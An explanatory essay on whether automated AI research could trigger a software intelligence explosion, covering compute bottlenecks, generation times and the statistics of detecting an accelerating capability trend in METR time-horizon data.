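Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting for experiments to run. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace compute and vice versa. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for example by choosing better ones. If it is below 1, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, and adding more of one without the other eventually achieves almost nothing.

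Davidson sets out the economists' objection, that limited compute would hold back software progress, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor, is about 0.83, only slightly below 1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. The pace would then fall as ideas became harder to find. This limit rules out a singularity but still allows a rapid burst of progress, which could be enough to cross a dangerous threshold.

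Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, and the companies did. They estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible if *r* is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them, so they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. Cheaper compute doesn't buy more of these experiments if each one also needs more compute. On this count σ came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. When σ is below 1, their model produces an explosion only if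 ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then have set off an explosion too.

Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 yearly observations and, in place of direct figures for research compute, on the assumption that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption was based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

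The dispute is over whether experiments must stay a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier model. If they must, better software doesn't let researchers run more of them, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier models in the same proportion. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, every gain in efficiency lets them run more. Eth and Davidson rely on fixed-size experiments being enough, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs. But an idea that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.

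Even a middle position, in which σ is exactly 1 and a shortage of compute slows progress without stopping it, weakens the case for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. On that assumption, *r* has to be divided by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced theirs only from 4 to 3 at the equivalent step. If they had divided it by three, their later adjustments would have left the median well below 1, and most of their simulated explosions would have slowed down after the first jump.

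The strongest form of the objection is that compute and researchers are strict complements. If they were, one of them should already have become a hard limit, because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude. This argument is weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, since the number of those may have changed much less.

### Data and the work that stays human

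Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Developers increasingly get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This works well for code and mathematics, and for much of AI research, where a program can test whether a change made training faster, but less well in biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments.

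Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Progress in the narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones speeding up. A time-horizon chart would probably show this, but it could bend upward while AI's ability to do harm outside software improves at the old rate.

All the calculations so far assume full automation. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. Each kind of task is necessary, so the tasks left to humans limit total output. If AI handles half the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output at most doubles when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. It rises at most about sixfold in Tadepalli's main case, where researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another.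 At 90% automation, the limits are tenfold and about 370-fold.

For the speed-up to sustain itself in this model, AI must keep taking over new tasks fast enough and keep using less compute on the tasks it already does. Without new tasks, the work still done by humans limits progress, and without the compute savings, the same compute is spread over more tasks and adds no automated researchers. Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1.

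The return on taking over tasks is estimated from METR's time horizons. Given how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1, but the estimate relies on the bold assumption that an AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon. The return on cheaper AI is 1.07, as given earlier. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of random draws from the plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also ignores compute for experiments.

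The return on cheaper AI is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing exactly how fast AI gets cheaper would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing time-horizon growth exactly would remove almost none. If Tadepalli is right, evaluators who want to know whether doubling times will keep shrinking should track the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance at least as closely as the time horizon.

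### What partial automation does to the curve

Partial automation can bend the curve upward even when *r* is below 1. As AI takes over more of the work, research output rises, and progress speeds up as long as this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When the remaining tasks prove hard to automate, the speed-up stops and the curve flattens. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. In one of their examples, training has two necessary stages and AI improves only one. Once that stage uses almost no resources, further improvements to it barely reduce the total.

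They also estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Self-reported gains at Anthropic suggest about 9% per point since early 2025, which they think is too high, though they add that the figure has probably been rising because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of them review the bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration and find no overwhelming evidence for any.

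Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the technology but also have a stronger motive to believe in it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may lean towards those who already took the idea seriously.

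Davidson and Houlden also tested a gradual version of their simulation, in which AI's contribution starts at 10% of the usual pace and grows over five years to the full speed-up. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60%, while the chance of ten years in one year rose to about 30%, probably because they also started from a higher *r* and gave software more room to improve. The gradual version would give a monitor much more warning than a sudden jump, because the pace rises for years before it peaks, although a growth spurt would begin the same way.

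## Why the length of each round of improvement matters

In the growth equation, every improvement in software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model, test it and start using it before it can help build its successor. The **generation time** is how long it takes to get from a better AI to the next AI it helps build. Ord borrowed the term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and argues that any explosion depends heavily on it.

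Smooth equations work well when the rounds are very short. If a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, and people often don't hear the steps. Rounds of AI improvement can last for months, so smooth equations may describe them less well.

### When a loop of rounds can reach infinity

Each round of improvement adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can only become infinite by a given date if infinitely many rounds finish before then. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, even one second.

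The length of the rounds therefore has to shrink towards zero. Ord revives a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which digital researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many finish within four years. If every doubling took two years, only two would finish in that time.

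Rounds can also shrink too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months, the total time grows without limit, as with the doublings that take 6/*n* months, so only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 months.

Ord's singularity theorem combines the two requirements. Writing Δ*A*ₙ for the gain in the *n*th round, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

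Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to infinity.

For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. For example, suppose the *n*th round lasts 1/*n* months and multiplies capability *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth round produces a number with more than 600 digits, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time because the round lengths have no finite total. If the *n*th round instead lasts 1/*n*^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n*, capability has grown by about 2 after four rounds, but it reaches infinity around month 101.

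The loop without a singularity is the more dangerous of the two. The theorem determines whether a curve has a vertical asymptote, but a dangerous level is finite, so a curve can reach it without having one.

### Two loops with the same doubling times

A doubling time mixes the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ / *A*ₙ₋₁)

The doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round brings more doublings. The table compares two hypothetical loops. In the first, every round takes three months and brings twice as many doublings as the last. In the second, every round brings one doubling and takes half as long as the last.

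| Round | Doubling time in both loops (months) | Fixed rounds: month, doublings so far | Halving rounds: month, doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6, 3 | 4.5, 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 9, 7 | 5.25, 3 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 12, 15 | 5.6, 4 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 30, 1,023 | 5.99, 10 |

Someone who knew only the doubling time of each round couldn't tell the two loops apart, but the halving loop reaches infinity in month 6, while the fixed loop is always finite. If the dangerous level is ten doublings away, the halving loop reaches it just before month 6. The fixed loop reaches it in month 12 and overshoots it by five doublings.

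The dates of the rounds would show how long each one takes, but outsiders don't see them. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and it can release several models from one long training run. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training (the long main training run) and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

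Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, even good measurements from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how far the generation time can eventually fall. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might look like the start of a singularity. If that pattern continues, capability grows as e^(0.05*t*²), which is finite at every date.

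### What a fixed delay does

Li and colleagues reach a similar result from the growth equation itself. In their version, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software, while the automated workforce runs on the software of some time τ ago, because new models take that long to deploy:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1−β) × *A*(*t* − τ)^λ

Substituting *B* = *A*^β turns this into

d*B*/d*t* = β*c* × *B*(*t* − τ)^*r*

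The right-hand side now contains only values from τ ago. If τ is three months, growth over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so *B* is still finite at the end of that period. The same argument applies to every later three-month period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore removes the singularity for every value of *r*. The result also holds when improvements arrive at random times.

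Growth is still extremely fast with the delay. If *r* is above 1, the logarithm of capability is eventually multiplied by *r* over each delay τ. With a three-month delay and *r* = 1.386, the logarithm doubles every 3 × ln 2 / ln 1.386 = 6.4 months. The logarithm is proportional to the number of times capability has doubled, so ten doublings would become twenty about half a year later and forty half a year after that. With a one-month delay, the logarithm would double every 2.1 months.

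Reaching that speed takes time. The next table adds a delay to the earlier example, in which the next doubling takes 3.6 months and the dangerous level is ten doublings away. With the delay, the automated workforce stays at its starting size for the first three months.

| Doublings completed by | Constant doubling time | Each 24% shorter, no delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
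| Month 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Month 9 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Month 12 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Month 18 | 5.0 | past the singularity | 6.3 |
| Month 24 | 6.7 | past the singularity | 10.2 |

The delay moves the dangerous level from month 14.2 to about month 24, but for the first year the delayed curve almost coincides with the straight line. The pace reaches twice its average over the first doubling in month 8.5 without the delay and in month 18.8 with it, which leaves 5.6 months and 5 months, respectively, before the dangerous level. The extra ten months all come before the acceleration is plain, so they only help people who were already preparing.

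The theorem applies only if every improvement takes effect after a delay. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback channel. Such a channel may exist, since a company can redesign a model's scaffolding (the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions) in far less time than it takes to train a model. Ord thinks this kind of loop would soon stop producing gains if the model itself didn't change.

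### How long a round takes now

Chan and colleagues' figure of three months or more for a training run comes from 2025 work by Epoch AI. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time at the frontier had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Developers lengthened their runs to put more computation into each model, whereas a singularity requires runs to get shorter.

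That trend has an economic limit, because chips and algorithms improve during a long run, and a company that had waited could train a better model for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a length the trend would reach around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). The same reasoning suggests that runs would get shorter in a software intelligence explosion, because a company whose software improved every week would lose more by committing to one training recipe for months.

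Developers can avoid long runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the training that follows pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training and more reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. A monitor who counted a new generation only when the flagship models moved to a new base model would have counted none in those 18 months, although capabilities rose a great deal. But SemiAnalysis attributes the long reliance on one base model partly to pre-training problems that OpenAI has since fixed, so this case doesn't show that post-training could sustain progress indefinitely.

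A company can also use better software to shorten its training runs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. This is the main argument in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, software has to double a sixth time to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger when progress accelerates quickly. In the 24% case, the pace doubles every 2.6 doublings, so one more would add nearly 40%. The argument assumes that developers can spread training over more chips at once, which may not work for very short runs.

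A simulation in the same note gives a bigger slowdown because research is fully automated from the start, so training runs have no time to shorten beforehand. Software doubles about once a month, and the first model took 100 days to train. Capabilities reach infinity after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run took 30 days instead, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when full automation arrives, though large gains from post-training or from running models more efficiently could change that.

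This simulation reaches infinity despite retraining because the AI improves continuously during training, with no gap between rounds. Ord's theorem and the delay result imply that any fixed gap would keep it from reaching infinity.

For a monitor, the singularity matters less than how short the rounds can get. Suppose each round brings one doubling, the first takes 3.6 months, and each is 24% shorter than the last until it reaches a floor:

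| Shortest possible round | Months to ten doublings |
|---|---|
| No floor | 14.2 |
| 1 month | 16.3 |
| 2 months | 22.4 |
| 3 months | 30.6 |

If each round of improvement takes at least three months, the lead time more than doubles, while a one-month minimum adds only two months. If post-training can produce an improved model in a few weeks, the length of pre-training runs offers little protection.

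### What a monitor would see

The three-month floor in the last table gives so much time partly because every round still brings only one doubling. Even if rounds can't get shorter, a larger and better workforce can make more progress in each one. In the delayed example, progress rises from 0.9 doublings in the first three months to 2.1 in the three months up to month 24. If we start from one-hour tasks and a new model arrives every three months, the model in month 21 would manage tasks of about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The next model, in month 24, would manage tasks of about 1,150 hours, or more than half a working year.

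If rounds have a fixed length and the gains double each round, the jumps are larger still. Models come out at one, three, seven and fifteen doublings, so evaluators have three data points before the dangerous level of ten. The third model is at an eighth of that level, and the next is at 32 times it. There would be no model in between to cause limited harm that people could learn from, and Ord counts this loss among the main dangers of faster progress. Three points are also very few for telling a curve from a line, and Li and colleagues find that large steps leave little time after a test can tell them apart.

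Short rounds produce more data points, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model. If each round brings one doubling and is 24% shorter than the last, the ninth round takes less than 13 days. Evaluators who needed two weeks per model would be falling behind before the tenth doubling, even if they had access to every model the day it was ready.

A floor on the generation time could also make the trend look normal again. Ord thinks a plausible explosion begins with ordinary exponential growth, then steepens as automation shortens the generation time. When the generation time can't fall further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability nears its ceiling. A monitor who saw the points settle back onto a straight line might conclude that the acceleration had ended, when progress was continuing at its highest speed yet.

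## How soon data could tell a curve from a straight line

Scores scatter around any trend, and the early part of an accelerating curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic plot. A few models above the old line could therefore reflect faster progress or just chance. How soon evaluators can tell which depends on how noisy the scores are, how many models they have tested and how well they knew the old trend.

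### A regression by hand

This invented example uses the ten-doubling case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the dangerous level arrives in month 23.4. One new model comes out every month from the start of the acceleration. Evaluators record each model's score in doublings, with a random error whose standard deviation σ is 0.6 doublings. An error of that size makes the measured task length about 50% too long or 33% too short.

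The evaluators fit the simplest curve there is, a quadratic:

score = *a* + *bt* + *ct*²

Here *t* is the time in months and *c* is the curvature, which is zero for a straight line. They compare their estimate of *c* with its standard error, the typical size of the error that noise alone would cause, and count it as a bend if it is more than two standard errors above zero. On a straight trend, noise would produce an estimate that high about 2% of the time.

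Over a window of *T* months, a straight line can imitate much of *t*², and the regression credits that part to *a* and *b*. What remains is (*t* − *T*/2)² − *T*²/12, a shallow bowl that is high at both ends of the window and low in the middle. The square of this remainder averages *T*⁴/180, so *n* evenly spaced models add up to *nT*⁴/180. Dividing σ by the square root of that sum gives

standard error of *c* ≈ σ√(180/*n*) / *T*²

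In month 21 there are 21 models, and the standard error of *c* is 0.6 × √(180/21) / 21² = 0.0040. The quadratic that best matches the true curve over those months has a *c* of 0.0079, so the bend has just reached two standard errors. By then the dangerous level is 2.4 months away, AI has completed 8.3 of the ten doublings, and progress is 2.4 times as fast as at the start. The fitted curve is still only 0.6 doublings above the best straight line at the ends of the window and 0.3 below it in the middle, which is no more than the typical error in a single score.

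Dating the alarm to when the true curvature reaches two standard errors is also optimistic, because at that point the estimate falls short of the threshold half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true curvature would have to be about 3.6 standard errors, and in this example the curvature has reached only 3 when the dangerous level arrives.

The next table varies the noise and adds the faster case, where each doubling takes 24% less time than the last and the dangerous level arrives in month 14.2. The alarm month is the month when the true bend reaches two standard errors.

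| Error in each score (doublings) | 10% case: alarm month | Months left | 24% case: alarm month | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 21.0 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 23.5 | 0 | 13.4 | 0.8 |

Halving the error from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the alarm come nearly four months earlier in the slower case. Testing two models a month instead of one has the same effect as dividing the error by 1.41, which moves the alarm from month 21 to month 19. If only one model is tested every three months, the alarm comes after the dangerous level has been reached.

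The real error may be near the bottom of the table. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a σ of about 0.9 if the errors follow a bell curve. Part of this error probably doesn't affect the test for a curve. If METR's whole task suite is easier than its human times suggest, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without bending it. An error that grows with task length is worse because it can create a bend or hide one, and METR trusts its longest horizon estimates least.

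The choice of statistical model, including the shape of the trend, adds to the uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with other assumptions about how an AI model's chance of success depends on how long a task takes humans. One alternative predicts the AI models' successes better than METR's standard curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data as of early that year and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They meant to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not offer a forecast of their own. Nine months later, METR still described capabilities as improving rapidly.

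### When improvements arrive at random

In the regression example, progress is perfectly smooth and all the uncertainty comes from measurement. Li and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which progress arrives in random steps and the observer measures it exactly.

In their model, each improvement multiplies capability by 1 + *h*, so *h* is 0.01 for a 1% improvement and 1 for a doubling. The wait for the next improvement is random, but its average gets shorter as capability rises. Each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + *h*)^ε, where ε is the growth exponent. Taking logarithms, each improvement adds a fixed amount to the log of the rate:

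ℓ = ε × ln(1 + *h*)

With ε at 0.39, an improvement that doubles capability has an ℓ of 0.27 and makes later improvements arrive 31% faster. One that raises capability by 1% has an ℓ of 0.0039 and speeds them up by 0.4%.

The observer records the waiting times of the first *n* improvements and then decides, once, between two explanations. Either the arrival rate has been constant, which means steady exponential growth, or its logarithm has risen by ℓ with every improvement. Li and colleagues ask how many improvements the observer needs to keep the chance of error at or below a chosen level, whichever explanation is true. For small ℓ the answer is

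*n*\* ≈ (12*z*²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where *z* depends on the error level and is 1.645 for 5%. The formula then becomes *n*\* ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3).

The power of two thirds arises because early waiting times provide almost no evidence and later ones provide much more. After *k* improvements, the log of the arrival rate differs from the log of the constant rate by *k*ℓ, and one waiting time then provides evidence of about (*k*ℓ)²/2. The first *n* waiting times together provide about ℓ²*n*³/6. This total has to reach a fixed amount before the test is reliable, so *n*³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and *n* to 1/ℓ^(2/3).

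The constant comes from the noise in that total, whose variance is about ℓ²*n*³/3. The total's average divided by its standard deviation is √(ℓ²*n*³/12), and setting this equal to *z* gives the formula.

If each improvement raises the pace by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements to detect the acceleration, but together they amount to half as much progress. Acceleration made of small steps therefore shows up earlier than acceleration made of large ones.

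Li and colleagues computed exact results for an ε of 0.39, an error level of 5% and a starting growth rate equivalent to a 4.5-month doubling time. The last column of the table below extends their calculation to a dangerous level ten doublings from the start.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average month of decision | Average months left to singularity (middle 90%) | Months left to ten doublings |
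|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) | 9.0 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) | 4.4 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) | 0.4 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | already passed |

If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer can tell exponential from faster-than-exponential growth with more than half of the time remaining. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer can't tell until progress is already eleven times as fast as at the start, about 12 days before the tenth doubling. If each improvement multiplies capability by ten, capability passes the dangerous level one step before the observer can tell.

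The size of a typical improvement therefore matters a great deal, but Li and colleagues say that nothing observable corresponds to it directly. Developers probably make many small improvements, which outsiders see only when a company releases a model that combines them. A test that uses only the record of releases can't do better than the best test on the full record of improvements.

### What the observer knows in advance

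Real evaluators know much less than this ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the old arrival rate, the size of any acceleration, and the date it would have begun. The observer also tests only once, after a number of improvements fixed beforehand.

If evaluators don't already know the old rate, they have to estimate it from the same record they are checking for a change in rate. Li and colleagues calculate, but haven't proved, that detecting the change would then take about 1.59 times as many improvements. Applying that factor to the table reduces the average time left to the singularity from 10.1 months to about 7.5 for 1% improvements, from 5.6 to about 2.9 for 10% improvements, and from 1.7 to about 0.4 for doublings.

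The regression example shows the same effect. Evaluators who knew the old line and the month in which it began to bend could treat every gap between a score and the line as evidence. The standard error of *c* would then be σ√(5/*n*)/*T*², a sixth of the earlier figure. With a σ of 0.6 and 10% shortening, the alarm would come about eight months sooner, around month 13 instead of month 21.

Evaluators know something about the old trend because they measured models before the bend. Two years of monthly models with the same noise would give its slope to within about 0.018 doublings a month, but the error in the line grows as they extend it. By month 14 of the acceleration, the extended line is typically off by half a doubling, while the true curve is only one doubling above the actual old trend.

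If the size of the acceleration is unknown, it may be too slight to distinguish from a constant rate, however many improvements the observer waits for. Li and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind is guaranteed to catch every acceleration. Evaluators first have to choose the smallest acceleration worth catching, and that choice isn't a statistical one. In the ten-doubling example, shortening each doubling by 5% brings the dangerous level forward by seven months, so even a mild acceleration could upset a plan.

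### Alarms that can sound at any time

Not knowing when a bend began complicates detection more than the other gaps do. If the trend ran straight for three years and bent three months ago, a quadratic fitted to the whole record will show almost no curvature, and a fit to the last three months would have almost no data. Evaluators could try every possible starting date and keep the one with the clearest bend, but testing so many dates makes them more likely to find a bend that is only noise.

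Statisticians have studied this problem, called change-point detection, since the 1950s, originally for industrial quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setting, in which observations follow one known pattern until some unknown moment and another pattern afterwards. After each observation, a rule either raises the alarm or waits. Statisticians judge the rule by its delay after a real change and by its average run length, the average time before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

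The best-known rule is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. For each observation, the monitor calculates the logarithm of how many times more probable that observation is if the change has happened than if it hasn't. It keeps a running total of these values, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because of the resets, years of uneventful data don't count against a recent change, so the monitor doesn't need to know when the change happened.

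Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated data. After 500 observations, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

Gary Lorden formalized this trade-off in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he considered only rules whose average run length was at least a chosen number, γ, and looked for the one with the shortest worst-case delay. CUSUM nearly achieves this minimum when false alarms are rare. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reports that T. L. Lai extended the result to dependent observations in 1998. The extension is useful here because each AI model builds on earlier ones and evaluators test many of them on the same tasks.

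When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is about ln γ divided by the average evidence in one observation, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. Suppose new models start scoring 0.3 doublings above the old line and stay there, with the usual error of 0.6. Each model provides evidence of 0.3² / (2 × 0.6²) = 0.125. If evaluators accept one false alarm in five years of monthly models, γ is 60 and ln γ is 4.1, so the shortest possible delay is about 33 months.

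An accelerating trend is easier to detect than a single jump because the gap between the data and the old trend keeps growing. Later observations therefore provide far more evidence than early ones, and the accumulated evidence passes the threshold sooner. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends CUSUM to changes of this kind. One of its applications is detecting the start of a new pandemic wave, when daily infections that had been steady begin to rise roughly exponentially.

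In the 10% example, a model in month 5 is 0.1 doublings above the old line and adds only 0.014 to the total, while a model in month 14 is a full doubling above it and adds 1.3. The expected total reaches the threshold of 4.1 at about month 14. Making false alarms ten times rarer, or one in fifty years, would raise the threshold to 6.4 and delay the alarm by about a month.

That calculation is a best case because it assumes that the old line is known exactly and that the shape of the bend is known. It also assumes that the gap keeps growing. Liang and colleagues' guarantee covers changes that fade only if they fade slowly, and it fails once the evidence in each new observation shrinks as fast as one over the number of observations since the change. For instance, someone tracking the pace of progress might miss a growth spurt that fades within a few models.

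Many monitors would do something cruder and rerun the ordinary regression after every new model. Each test has about a 2% chance of a false alarm, and there is a new test every month. If the tests were independent, 20 of them would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. The true figure is lower because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still far above 2%. Li and colleagues warn against reusing their error bounds in this way, and they leave open the problem of finding the best alarm in their model when the starting date is unknown.

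Noise also makes false alarms more common. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tested an acceleration detector on simulated data. As the noise went from low to high, the share of real accelerations it caught fell from 95% to 85%, and the share of other trends it wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 15%. If 100 of every 1,000 trends were accelerating, the detector would flag 85 of them at high noise, along with 135 of the other 900, so about three in five alarms would be false.

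Orban, however, counts growth as superexponential when its third derivative is positive, which is also true of ordinary exponential growth. Orban's figures therefore don't measure how well a detector can tell the two apart.

### A singularity dated to 13 November 2026

Some false alarms come from trends that really did accelerate. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

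population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (years left)^0.99

"Years left" counts down to 2026.87, a date that also comes from the fit, with an error of 5.5 years either way. The curve missed the population estimates by only about 7% on average. In the notation of the AI models, the growth exponent is about 1.01, so each doubling of the population takes roughly half as long as the last.

Von Foerster and colleagues also explained the growth with a feedback loop. For most animals, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. They suggested that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming the limits of its environment and grows faster.

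The data gave them reasons for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own uncertainty at about 10 years. But these forecasts converge on the date that the model itself gave, which does not show that the date was right.

The doomsday date, 13 November 2026, passed last month with a world population of a little over 8 billion. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), Gibbs quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity and wanted to draw attention to the limits that would stop the growth. The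 1960 paper supports this reading, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady and estimates that this would require halving the birth rate. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but the formula kept giving good forecasts until the early 1990s. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, so it took decades of slower growth for the real population to fall behind. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2016 the formula gave 17 billion, more than twice the real number.

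The growth rate would have revealed the failure much sooner than the total did. For the population to stay on the curve, its growth rate had to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993, but it fell. A time horizon is a level, like a population count, so a monitor who only checks whether new models are above the old line could keep reporting an acceleration long after it has ended. Checking the latest doubling time as well would help, although an estimate of it from a few noisy scores is much less certain than the level.

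No false-alarm threshold would have prevented the mistake of 1960. Change-point methods limit how often a monitor reports a bend that isn't there, but the bend in the 1960 data was real and spanned two thousand years. The mistake was extending it into the future. The published margin of 5.5 years covered only the uncertainty in the fit, and left out the possibility that, as Cohen puts it, people might choose to have fewer children. Similarly, a clear bend in AI data would show that doubling times had been getting shorter, but not how long they would keep shrinking.

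## The time-horizon record from 2019 to 2026 as a test of detection

METR's time-horizon series includes a real acceleration that can be used to check these calculations. Time horizons began to double faster at some point in 2024, and evaluators published several dated estimates as the evidence built up, so the record shows how long detection took.

### Three estimates of the pace

METR's first estimate, published in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, was that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but based this on only six models. METR also fitted a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, but the exponential matched the data much better.

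The next estimate, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), came out in January 2026. METR had enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times, in days, came out like this:

| Period | Old tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
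| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

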